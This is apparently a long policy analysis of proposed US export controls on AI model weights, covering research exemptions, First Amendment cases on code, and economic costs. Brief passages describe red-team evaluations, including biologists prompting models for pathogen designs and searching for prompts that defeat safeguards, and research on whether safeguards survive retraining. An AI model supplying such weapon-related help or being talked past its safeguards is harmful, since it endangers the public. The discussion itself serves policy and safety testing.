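President Reagan's officials faced a similar problem when they worried that the Soviet Union was getting American technology through universities. In September 1985 Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which made it policy that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. If federally funded university research is too dangerous to share, the government is supposed to classify it.

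Under this policy, a professor can tell fairly easily which rules apply. Classified work needs cleared staff and locked rooms, and everything else is open to any student. An export control on weights would add a third kind of work, unclassified but restricted, which the directive was meant to keep rare.

Whether weights fall within the policy depends on who trained them and why. The Allen Institute for AI has a strong case because it trains models in order to publish them, partly with federal money. OpenAI's closed weights are plainly proprietary. A company that publishes the weights of a model it also uses in its products falls in between, a situation no one had reason to consider when the directive was written.

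BIS has written the policy into section 734.8 of the EAR. The regulations do not cover technology and software that result from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose this protection if they accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. The protection also does not extend to controlled technology that they bring in to do the research. A group that trains its own model for publication can therefore share checkpoints with an Indian student before the paper comes out, but a group that starts from a company's controlled weights needs a licence to give her those weights, even if it plans to publish everything it learns. If BIS controlled powerful weights, the second case would be more common, because few universities can afford to train a large model.

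NSDD-189 gives researchers little to rely on in a dispute with BIS because it is a presidential policy and allows restrictions provided for by statutes such as the Export Control Reform Act. BIS could also amend section 734.8. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) sets a broader aim that efforts to protect sensitive research must respect Americans' liberties "without unduly slowing the pace of innovation", but researchers cannot use that aim to get a licence.

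### What earlier restrictions did to research

The United States has never enforced a control on published weights, so nobody has measured how one would affect science. The closest comparisons come from biology and from the government's efforts to limit Chinese access to American research.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules on who may possess certain dangerous pathogens. Laboratories had to register, staff had to pass security checks, and citizens of some countries could not have access. *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research* (Dias, Reyes-González and colleagues, 2010) examined published papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium outside the rules, for comparison.

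Ebola and anthrax research both grew after the restrictions. More scientists published more papers, and more institutions worked together. American and foreign scientists wrote more joint papers on Ebola, but fewer in anthrax research that didn't require live, virulent bacteria. Scientists also entered and left these fields faster than they did in *Klebsiella* research. The largest cost was financial, with each paper taking roughly two to five times as much federal funding as before. Some of that increase probably reflects the sudden rise in biodefence budgets, since a laboratory that is still hiring and building publishes little.

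These rules limited access to something scientists needed for their experiments, as a control on weights would. But a laboratory that handles anthrax already has locks and safety officers. Most computer science departments would have to start from nothing, and they could not count on a large increase in funding to make up for the trouble.

In 2018, amid suspicion of scientists with ties to China, the National Institutes of Health began investigating researchers it thought had hidden foreign connections. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) uses the publications of more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 to compare Americans who had worked with colleagues in China with Americans who had worked with colleagues in other countries. After 2018 the first group became less productive relative to the second, especially when the measure of productivity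 included how influential the papers were. The agency investigated only a few hundred people, so most of the effect must have come from caution or lost partnerships among everyone else.

An investigation that can end a career is more frightening than a licence application, so this result probably overstates the effect of a routine control on weights. It may be a better guide to the effect of a sudden order with criminal penalties, such as the one Commerce sent Anthropic.

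*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that between 2016 and 2019 Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did come became 4 percent less likely to stay afterwards. Visa policy, the trade war and public hostility all changed in those years, so nobody can say how much a licensing rule alone would add. But it would also discourage students from coming and staying, in a field where American laboratories depend heavily on students from abroad.

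### Export rules and safety testing

Export controls can also interfere with tests of whether a model is dangerous. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how existing rules on biological information do this, even though none of them mentions AI.

To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer hires biologists to test it. They ask the model to design a pathogen's genetic sequence and write the matching laboratory instructions, hold long conversations with it about planning an attack, and look for prompts that get around its safeguards. If the model is dangerous, the records of these tests will contain information that could help someone make or use such a weapon.

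The EAR control unpublished information about how to produce certain pathogens and toxins, including Nipah virus and ricin. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control information on agents adapted for military use. A company's confidential test results do not count as published, so if an American tester in Washington emails them to a British colleague in Palo Alto, the email may be an export to Britain. Many of the best experts on biological weapons are foreign, and one round of tests could need several authorisations from two departments.

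An authorisation can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing in weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues describe three bad choices for a company: delay its model, exclude foreign experts and test less well, or break the law. Even Americans working without foreign experts face some legal doubt, because the EAR forbid them to give any help they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. A tester who gets a model to explain how to modify a virus should not be violating this rule, but BIS has not said so clearly.

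The problem is smaller for citizens of Australia Group countries, because the EAR require no licence to share much of this information with them. The group's 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. BIS and the State Department can also grant authorisations that last several years. The ITAR are stricter, and their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover biological agents.

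The evidence that export controls hinder safety testing comes from legal analysis and one company's complaint. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that the controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for a general authorisation. Nobody has published a count of tests that companies delayed or narrowed because of the controls. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that the same rules give companies a reason to test, because a developer could be responsible if its public model gave controlled information to a foreigner.

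If BIS put weights on the control list, a foreign expert who needed to examine or retrain a model would need a licence for its weights as well as for the results. On its face, the June 2026 order meant that Anthropic needed a licence even to let Britain's AI Security Institute send Fable 5 a question. Commerce could avoid this by exempting approved testers from any control on weights. Bloomfield and colleagues propose such an exemption for biological tests, limited to people from low-risk countries and to organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government.

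### Research that needs the weights

How much a control would cost depends on whether scientists could do the same work through a developer's servers.

| Research | What the researchers do | Would hosted access be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the medical advice chatbots give | Send questions and grade the answers | Yes |
| Studying how people use AI at work | Record volunteers' conversations | Yes |
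| Finding prompts that defeat safeguards | Try many prompts, sometimes using the weights to calculate which words to change | Partly, if the developer allows it |
| Testing whether safeguards survive retraining | Retrain the model, then repeat dangerous requests | Only if the developer offers retraining and permits this use |
| Finding where a model stores a fact | Read and change its internal calculations | Not through an ordinary API |
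| Tracing when a model learned a skill | Compare checkpoints saved during training | No |
| Repeating an experiment years later | Run exactly the same file | Only if the developer has kept that version available |

The work in the sixth row requires more than the finished model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, published 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, saved from before training began until it ended. Researchers can use them to see whether a model learned a skill gradually or all at once, and what data it was trained on just before. Closed developers have similar checkpoints but no commercial reason to let outsiders compare them.

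The fourth row matters for policy on open weights because a government that wants to know whether a developer can release weights safely needs people to try to remove the safeguards. They can do this properly only with a copy of the weights.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that the choice isn't simply between open and closed models. A developer could publish its training code and keep the weights, or give selected researchers the kind of secure access proposed for auditors. Secure access would work for several rows of the table, though the developer could again turn people away. The most powerful open models are also so large that many universities can't afford to run them, so a control limited to those models would hinder academics less than one might expect from the number of downloads.

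### Why courts protected source code

In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others warned the US Commerce Department in writing that courts might apply the First Amendment's protection of free speech to export controls on publishing model weights. They relied on cases about encryption software from a time when the government controlled it much like a weapon.

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the source code and a paper about it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence for both. He sued, and a district judge ruled that source code was speech. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, agreed.

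The panel majority reasoned mainly that people write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers used it to discuss ideas because code states a method exactly and lets colleagues check it. The judges expressed no view on object code. The dissenting judge saw encryption code as a tool for encrypting messages, even if academics might learn from reading it.

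The panel had decided that Snuffle was speech, so it treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. It found that officials had too much discretion, that they faced no firm deadline, and that applicants had no access to a court.

The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion. The Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) notes that the rehearing never took place because the case had become moot. *Bernstein* is therefore not binding on any court, though judges still cite its reasoning. Its lack of binding force matters for AI because Anthropic and OpenAI are both in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's precedents would apply.

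In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show students how computers work. The court compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. Because code also makes computers do things, the court told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict speech if it has an important aim other than suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than it needs to. The appeals court did not decide whether the export rules met that test. Its ruling is binding only in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

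A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit in New York held that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, including its object code. But the court still upheld the ban on distributing the program, reasoning that Congress was targeting what it did to a DVD.

### The Third Circuit's narrower approach

The most recent appellate ruling concerns Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns. New Jersey made it a crime to send such files to residents who are not licensed gun makers. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, dismissed the company's challenge.

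The judges agreed that code can be speech, but not that it always is. They wrote that a musical score is always expressive, while some code only makes a machine do something. They borrowed the law professor Orin Kerr's comparison that robbing a bank is an excellent way to teach someone how to rob a bank, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. A court must consider the code's technical form, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose, and what it communicates, if anything. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a commentary in *Richmond's Journal of Law and Technology*, treats these as a new five-factor test.

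Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint what its files were or how people used them, and it had turned down a chance to add those facts. The court did not decide whether files for printing guns are speech.

The company has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the appeals courts now disagree and asking whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates "without more" (Defense Distributed, 2026). New Jersey at first declined to respond, but the justices asked it for a response in September, and it filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court docket (*Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). Such a request shows that at least one justice was interested, though the Court turns down most petitions.

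### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that the encryption cases do not extend to weights. A programmer can read the source code that trains a small model and understand it in minutes, but even an expert cannot read the resulting weights. People publish weights so that others can run the model. For these reasons, weights are more like object code than like Snuffle.

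Several other writers agree. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, describe sharing weights as conduct. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* similarly argues that a law against dangerous weights targets what the weights do. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms engineers write and discuss, but not the weights those algorithms produce.

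Paradis (2024) disagrees, at least about language models. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* argues that the weights are data representing a huge collection of human speech. People choose what goes into the collection, much as an editor chooses the contents of an anthology, and their choices affect what the model says. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms help with the selection.

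Paradis also answers the objection that nobody can read weights. Nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either, and the First Amendment still protects the music. The comparison is good but incomplete, because a disc player recovers the songs the musician recorded, while a model produces new text that its developer never saw and may strongly dislike. Salib uses this difference to argue that a model's answers are neither the user's speech nor the developer's. *NetChoice* may also help Paradis less than it first appears. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* observes that almost every justice in that case expressed doubt about whether using AI tools is protected speech.

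The Third Circuit's approach could give different results for the same kind of file when applied to weights. A company that posts weights so that customers can build chatbots is distributing a product. EleutherAI posts checkpoints so that other scientists can study how training works, which is closer to what cryptographers did with source code. Kerr would reply that people can learn about anything by studying it, and that a padlock does not become speech because a locksmith learns from taking it apart. But scientists also publish raw data that nobody can understand without a computer, and they would be surprised if the government could freely stop them. Rozenshtein accepts that weights share something with scientific data, but answers that people mainly use weights to run a model.

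The argument that people cannot read weights may also weaken with time. Researchers can already find a direction in a model's activations that represents gender, as the bias auditors did. If such methods improve, experts may be able to examine weights to learn what a developer taught a model, though this would still be a minor use compared with running the model.

On the present evidence, Rozenshtein seems right about most releases, and the strongest exception is a release made for research. Another is a release that someone might make to protest regulation, because a court would then have to consider the protest. Third, even if weights themselves are not speech, a ban on them could burden the speech of people who use models to write, as a ban on printing presses would burden speech. Rozenshtein replies that most people can use a hosted model instead. That is true for someone drafting an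 essay, but less so for a journalist who cannot send confidential documents to a company's server.

The two sides are closer on policy than they first appear. Paradis would apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling aim and a narrowly tailored rule, but accepts that national security laws sometimes pass it. Under either standard, the government could more easily defend a ban on models that can break into hospital networks than a ban on every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The government would also have to explain what a ban achieves if people can already download an equally dangerous model from China.

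### Safeguards in a licensing scheme

Vagle proposes building speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. This is practical because if Congress leaves the protections out and a court later finds that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole system when the government most needs it.

The usual model for such protections is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state system for censoring films. Under that ruling, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time. The speaker must be able to get a prompt court ruling, and the censor must go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. The *Bernstein* panel used this standard against the encryption rules.

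Today's export-control system would do badly on the same test, because it sets no deadline for the President, allows little court review and leaves the applicant to persuade the government. The government can send an is-informed letter without a published standard. To meet the *Freedman* requirements for weights, Congress would need to set a final deadline, define what makes a model too dangerous to publish, and require the government to prove to a judge that a model fits that definition. The judge could examine secret evidence in private. Officials would have time for this before a planned release.

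Even if the First Amendment applies to models, Mark and Scher expect courts to accept a licensing system that has procedures of this sort. They are much less confident that courts would let the government classify AI research. Banning a paper about a training method would be a prior restraint of the most suspect kind, and the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. It would probably find it harder to stop a paper that explains how to build a model than to stop the model itself.

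*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. The Court has not ruled on weights themselves.

### Informational materials

Developers may also have a defence that does not depend on the Constitution. In 1988 Congress passed the Berman Amendment, which stops the President from using sanctions to block trade in books, films and other "informational materials". Congress later added compact discs, CD-ROMs, artworks and news feeds, and made the protection apply regardless of format. The same limit applies to controls under the Export Control Reform Act. Harvard Law Review describes the amendment as a counterpart of the published exclusion, since both protect free access to information.

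Courts have applied the exemption for informational materials to new technology. In 2020 two federal judges blocked parts of the Trump administration's ban on TikTok, partly because the exemption covers the videos people share there. A developer could argue that it also covers model weights because they are information in digital form, even if a court decides they are not speech.

The government has two good replies. The Treasury's sanctions rules do not extend the exemption to software that is subject to the EAR, and weights are at least as functional as most software. The amendment itself excludes exports that the government controls for national security under the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress has since repealed most of that act, so lawyers could argue about how the exclusion works now. But a court would probably hesitate to conclude that Congress's protection of CD-ROMs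 extends to model weights that can be used to break into computer networks.

The exemption seems more likely to cover a model's answers, which are often ordinary text, than its weights. Legion LegalTech raised both arguments in its lawsuit, but the judge never ruled on either.

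## What controls would cost growth and competition

Controls on weights would take up research time and cost money. American developers may lose foreign sales, and companies that build on their models may have to pay more for alternatives. Developers would also have to spend money on compliance, which is harder for small ones, and customers abroad may switch to suppliers that the US government cannot cut off. These effects differ greatly between closed weights, open weights and hosted access.

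### Lost foreign sales

Lost sales are mainly a problem for closed developers, which charge foreign customers for access and may want to keep copies of their weights in data centres abroad. A developer that gives its weights away loses no sales directly when BIS stops it from publishing them. The order against Anthropic lasted only eighteen days, so the best evidence comes from earlier controls on physical goods.

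BIS has added hundreds of Chinese companies and institutions to lists of buyers that need a licence or extra checks. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve, examines what happened to the American firms that had been selling to them. It compares these suppliers with American firms of similar size in the same industry that sold to other Chinese customers.

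In the 20 days after BIS named a customer, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5 percent more than movements in the wider market would explain. The loss averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled about $130 billion for all 156. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6 percent lower and their employment 6.6 percent lower than at comparable firms, though they did not significantly cut investment in buildings and equipment. They also failed to replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or allied countries.

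The $130 billion is a fall in the companies' market value, not a yearly loss. Some of it reached ordinary savers. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds holding shares in such companies had lower returns.

Most of these suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery. A factory that loses a large customer is left with the machines and staff that served that customer. A company that hosts an AI model can use the same chips to serve somebody else, and may do so within days if it is short of computing power. A licence requirement for sending closed weights to a few countries would therefore probably cost less than these results suggest. But BIS's lists name particular buyers, while the June order barred every foreigner, so a similar order lasting a year could cost far more.

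### Whether lost sales reduce research

Critics of export controls often argue that companies with less revenue will do less research. *Decoupling Risks* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that wants to keep chip controls to a minimum, estimates that American chipmakers would lose $77 billion in yearly sales if they could sell nothing to China. These companies spend 17.7 percent of their revenue on research and development, so ITIF multiplies the two numbers to estimate that they would cut that spending by about $14 billion.

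This calculation assumes its result, because it holds the share of revenue spent on research constant. It also estimates the effect of a complete break with China, which the United States has not imposed.

In practice, large chip companies spent more on research after new export controls. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher, compares the research spending of 30 such companies in the two years before and after new controls. After the Commerce Department restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, spending rose by about 30 percent at both affected and unaffected companies. After the October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, it rose by 68 percent at affected companies and 27 percent at the others.

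Controls on AI chips didn't cause that jump. The affected companies supplied AI data centres just as demand for them surged, and they might have spent even more without the controls. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Implications of Semiconductor Export Controls on the Innovation Activity*, Compton (2026) used a more formal comparison and also found no significant effect on research. The evidence for lost sales is therefore much better than that for lost research. AI developers are in a similar boom, so a control on their models could do some harm without any visible fall in their spending.

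### Companies that build on open models

The ten-person company with the tutoring app could also pay more if BIS blocks the next version of its open model and the company has to buy access to a closed one. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, compares two models that had the same overall score in January 2026. The open Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. If the app handles a million lessons a month at 20,000 tokens each, the company would pay $24,000 a month for Kimi and $96,200 for GPT-5.2. The difference is about $870,000 a year, enough to pay several of its ten employees.

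An American control on American weights would not by itself force the company to pay this, because it could download a Chinese model instead. It would lose only the difference in quality between the blocked model and the best one still available. That difference is small for most purposes while the best open models are Chinese, but it would be larger for a company that cannot use Chinese models. In a July letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton said he wants to ban all federal contractors from using them (Cotton, 2026). Such a ban would make contractors the users most dependent on American open weights.

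American companies already build on Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5 and offered it at an eighth of the price of the leading models, according to the venture investor Tunguz. Cotton's letter also mentions an Airbnb chatbot that runs on Alibaba's Qwen.

But Cotton goes too far in repeating an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. The figure seems to come from Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* reports that he later clarified he meant 80 percent of the applicants that use open models, which are 20 to 30 percent of all applicants. That is 16 to 24 percent of the start-ups that approached one investor.

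Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face for *The ATOM Report*. By March 2026, people had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times. In February 2026, 70 percent of new models adapted from an existing one were based on a Chinese model, up from 10 percent in November 2023. Lambert and Brand run a project to promote American open models, so a large Chinese lead helps their case, but they publish their list of models and explain the weaknesses of the data. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, because an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds hundreds of downloads a year, while a company that downloads a model once and serves a million customers adds one.

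Their data also suggest that a control on powerful weights would not affect most downloads. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the total, and few of these would be dangerous enough for BIS to restrict. But American developers do better among large models. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had roughly 17 to 20 times the downloads that Lambert and Brand would expect for their size and age. A control that covered such models would affect more users than the overall figures suggest.

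Scientists also favor Chinese open-weight models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) finds that Chinese models account for 60.5 percent of open-weight use in research papers that rely on a single model family. Qwen alone appears in 22 percent of those papers, compared with 1.9 percent for Google's Gemma and 0.7 percent for GPT-OSS.

### What open models are worth

Economists have long struggled to value open-source software because it has no market price. Sponsors with a stake in the results also fund much of the research. For example, the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025) describes a 2025 study of open-source AI's economic value that Meta commissioned while it was giving away its Llama models.

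*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) provides the most useful estimate for export controls. Nagle works at MIT and at the Linux Foundation, which supports open software. The estimate uses data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models and handles just under 1 percent of the market.

They first looked for customers who had paid for a closed model when an open one was both cheaper and better on standard tests. If all of them had switched, average prices would have fallen by over 70 percent. In a market of about $35 billion, that would have saved $24.8 billion in 2025. Customers did not make these savings, so a ban on open models could not take them away, and opponents of controls should not present $24.8 billion as the yearly cost of a ban.

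Nagle and Yue then estimated that customers who already used open models would lose between $350 million and $1.23 billion if they had to switch to closed ones. This is the better starting point, but it excludes models that people run on their own computers, models they have retrained, and the value of what developers learn from one another's models.

It is also probably too low for 2026. In 2025, open models handled about 20 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts their share at 69.1 percent in a later snapshot. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the rest of the market has probably changed less.

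### The burden on small developers

A company has to spend money on complying with export controls before it exports anything. It must work out whether a model is covered, check who has access to it, apply for licences and keep records. Suppose this takes two employees and a lawyer, who together cost $500,000 a year. A developer with $5 million in revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $5 billion would spend 0.01%.

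Nobody seems to have measured what export controls would cost small AI developers. The industry group TechNet (2025) told Commerce that the AI Diffusion Rule would make exporters collect worldwide sales data, including from foreign competitors, and that this would be difficult and costly. It gave no amounts and was mostly discussing chips. After the order against Anthropic, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal checks on users' nationality, which Anthropic had lacked (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

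The design of a control matters more than the paperwork it requires. A high threshold for training computation, such as 10^26 operations, would spare almost all small developers, because any company that can afford that much computation can also afford legal advice. Rules that cover adapted models are a greater danger to small firms. A start-up can retrain a large open model on legal documents for a few thousand dollars, and such rules could then apply to it.

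If BIS required a licence for each adapted version of a controlled model, it would soon have more applications than it could manage. Luong reports that developers have made more than 100,000 models from Qwen. An equally popular American model subject to controls could generate more than twice the 40,000 or so applications that BIS handles in a year. BIS could avoid this by exempting adapted versions that add no dangerous ability, but someone would still have to test whether they do.

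### Customers who go elsewhere

A foreign hospital that runs its records system on an American model has to consider what happens if Washington switches the model off. After the June order, politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands called access to the best models "critical infrastructure" that they needed to control better, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the order made a strong case for building models outside the United States. The Commerce Department has withdrawn the order but could impose another.

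It is too early to know how many customers have left. Sureka cites figures showing that four of the five most popular models on OpenRouter in the first two weeks of June were Chinese. The order can't have caused this, because it arrived on the evening of 12 June. Price is a more likely explanation, since DeepSeek's main model cost about a sixtieth as much as Fable 5.

Experience with earlier controls suggests that customers find other suppliers. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese companies on BIS's lists replaced lost American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that non-American firms already selling to the listed companies increased their revenue. American suppliers also ended relationships more often with Chinese buyers that BIS had not listed, and started fewer new ones, probably because they feared that the goods would end up with a listed company.

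Controls can also encourage foreign companies to develop their own technology. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) studied a 2007 American rule on civilian goods with military uses. The Chinese firms affected by the rule increased research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent compared with firms that bought similar goods just outside it.

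American allies would take over most of the lost chip sales. In ITIF's model, South Korean, European, Taiwanese and Japanese firms gain about $62 billion of the $77 billion that American chipmakers lose, and Chinese firms gain $9 billion. For AI models, however, the main alternatives to American ones are Chinese. Lambert and Brand count only 163 million downloads of European models, about a seventh of the Chinese total. An American order that frightens a customer in Kenya or Brazil is therefore more likely to help a Chinese developer.

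Those customers may be hard to win back. Lawfare compares Chinese open weights to the cheap telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to Ethiopia twenty years ago. The weights cost almost nothing, but a government that builds its services around them may come to depend on Chinese cloud companies and engineers. This dependence seems less serious for models than for telephone networks. A customer with a copy of the weights can keep running it whatever the supplier does, and can often move to another model by changing some software and repeating its tests.

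Customer trust may matter more to closed developers than this ease of switching suggests. Nagle and Yue found that many customers stayed with closed models that were more expensive and scored worse. They could not determine why, but one possible reason is confidence in the supplier, which a sudden shutdown would damage.

### Who gains from a control

Open models hold down the price of closed ones. Any company with enough computers can host an open model, and competition among hosts keeps the price close to the cost of running it. A closed developer that charges much more has to offer something better. If BIS restricted open weights, closed developers would have less reason to keep their prices low. Federal Trade Commission staff have praised open models partly because they help keep prices down.

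In July 2026, nearly 200 start-ups and their supporters urged the White House not to ban the use of foreign models in the United States, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*. The group, which included the start-up investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton, warned that losing Chinese open models would put hundreds of young companies out of business and leave the market to Anthropic and OpenAI. A control on American weights alone would protect closed developers much less, because they would still have to compete with Moonshot and Alibaba, which might benefit most from the control.

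Closed developers have not openly asked for this protection. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, 2026), and Amodei also says he opposes a ban on open weights. Their companies would still benefit from a ban, so officials should check any warnings from them about open models against independent tests.

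Part of start-ups' loss would be a transfer to other American companies. If the tutoring company pays OpenAI an extra $72,200 a month, most of that money stays in the American economy. The country loses less than the company does, and its loss is mainly the products that nobody builds at the higher price.

A control that covers only closed models can instead encourage developers to publish their weights. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted open weights because BIS judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*. A developer could therefore have escaped the control by publishing the weights that BIS wanted to keep secure. Few would have done so for that reason alone. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate cost to a developer,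 so companies that publish must be counting on later gains. TechNet asked Commerce to remove the distinction between open and closed models.

A letter to one company can also help its rivals, even if nobody intends it to. In June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though it could find the same flaws, so a customer who had built a product on Fable 5 could move to OpenAI that weekend. The advantage was probably modest because Fable 5 was three days old, Anthropic's older models remained available, and OpenAI soon limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An order that lasted six months and covered a company's main product could decide which firm led the market. Commerce could largely prevent this by testing all comparable models and applying the same standard to each.

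### Whether free release discourages investment

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argues that open models are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. A developer has to recover the cost of training while its model is still ahead. Suppose training costs $3 billion and the model earns $500 million a month until somebody publishes an equally good one. The developer makes a profit if its lead lasts nine months, because it earns $4.5 billion, but loses money if the lead lasts only five months and it earns $2.5 billion.

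The problem is worse if the open developer trained its model on the closed model's answers. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi writes that such models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Start-ups would get cheap models for a while, but eventually there might be fewer good closed models to copy.

Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. Companies have not stopped investing so far. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025 and would spend over $400 billion in 2026, while open models were catching up. The evidence is imperfect because much of the money goes to data centres that can also run open models. But closed developers still collected over 95 percent of the revenue on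 OpenRouter in 2025, so open competitors had not eliminated the reward for being ahead.

Even if Ball is right, an export control on American weights would do little to restore that reward. The developer in the example would still lose its lead when Moonshot published a comparable model. Better defences against distillation would address the problem more directly.

Unrestricted release can also reduce growth by making attacks easier. A factory that closes for a week because of ransomware loses output, and other factories then spend more on protection. Keeping weights private lets a developer cut off an attacker's access to the model, though it does not prevent all such losses, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

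### A break-even calculation

A control is worth its economic cost if it prevents more harm than it causes. For a single year, this means:

p × D × f > C

Here *C* is the yearly cost of the control. *D* is the damage from one disaster, such as a wave of attacks on hospitals and banks, that published weights would make possible. *p* is the yearly chance of such a disaster without the control, and *f* is the share of that risk the control removes.

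Here *C* is $1 billion, near the top of Nagle and Yue's range for what current users would lose without open models. This is high for a control that covers only powerful American weights, but it allows for benefits they did not count and for growth since 2025. There is no comparable estimate of *D* or *p*, so the table shows how likely a disaster would have to be for the control to break even.

The values of *f* come from the earlier example, in which software companies repair flaws while an American laboratory withholds its weights. Exposure to attack fell by 67 percent with quick repairs and a five-month lead, and by 14 percent with slow repairs and a three-month lead. The calculation assumes that risk falls by the same percentages.

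| Damage from one disaster | Control removes 67% of the risk | Control removes 14% | Control removes none |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 15% a year | 71% a year | Never breaks even |
| $100 billion | 1.5% a year | 7.1% a year | Never breaks even |
| $1 trillion | 0.15% a year | 0.71% a year | Never breaks even |

Uncertainty about the control's cost matters less than uncertainty about the disaster it is meant to prevent. If a disaster would cause $100 billion in damage and the control removes 67 percent of the risk, the break-even chance is 1.5 percent at a cost of $1 billion. It falls to 0.5 percent at the bottom of Nagle and Yue's range and rises to 1.8 percent at the top. Reasonable people could disagree about the chance or size of a disaster by a factor of a hundred.

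Whether a control is justified depends first on what share of the risk it removes. If it removes none, no disaster is large enough to justify it. This is roughly the case for an American model that is no more dangerous than a Chinese one anyone can download. Officials can also measure this share better than the other inputs, by testing the model against foreign ones and finding out how quickly defenders install fixes. Once the share is well above zero, the answer depends mostly on how likely and how damaging a disaster would be, and officials can make little more than informed guesses about either.

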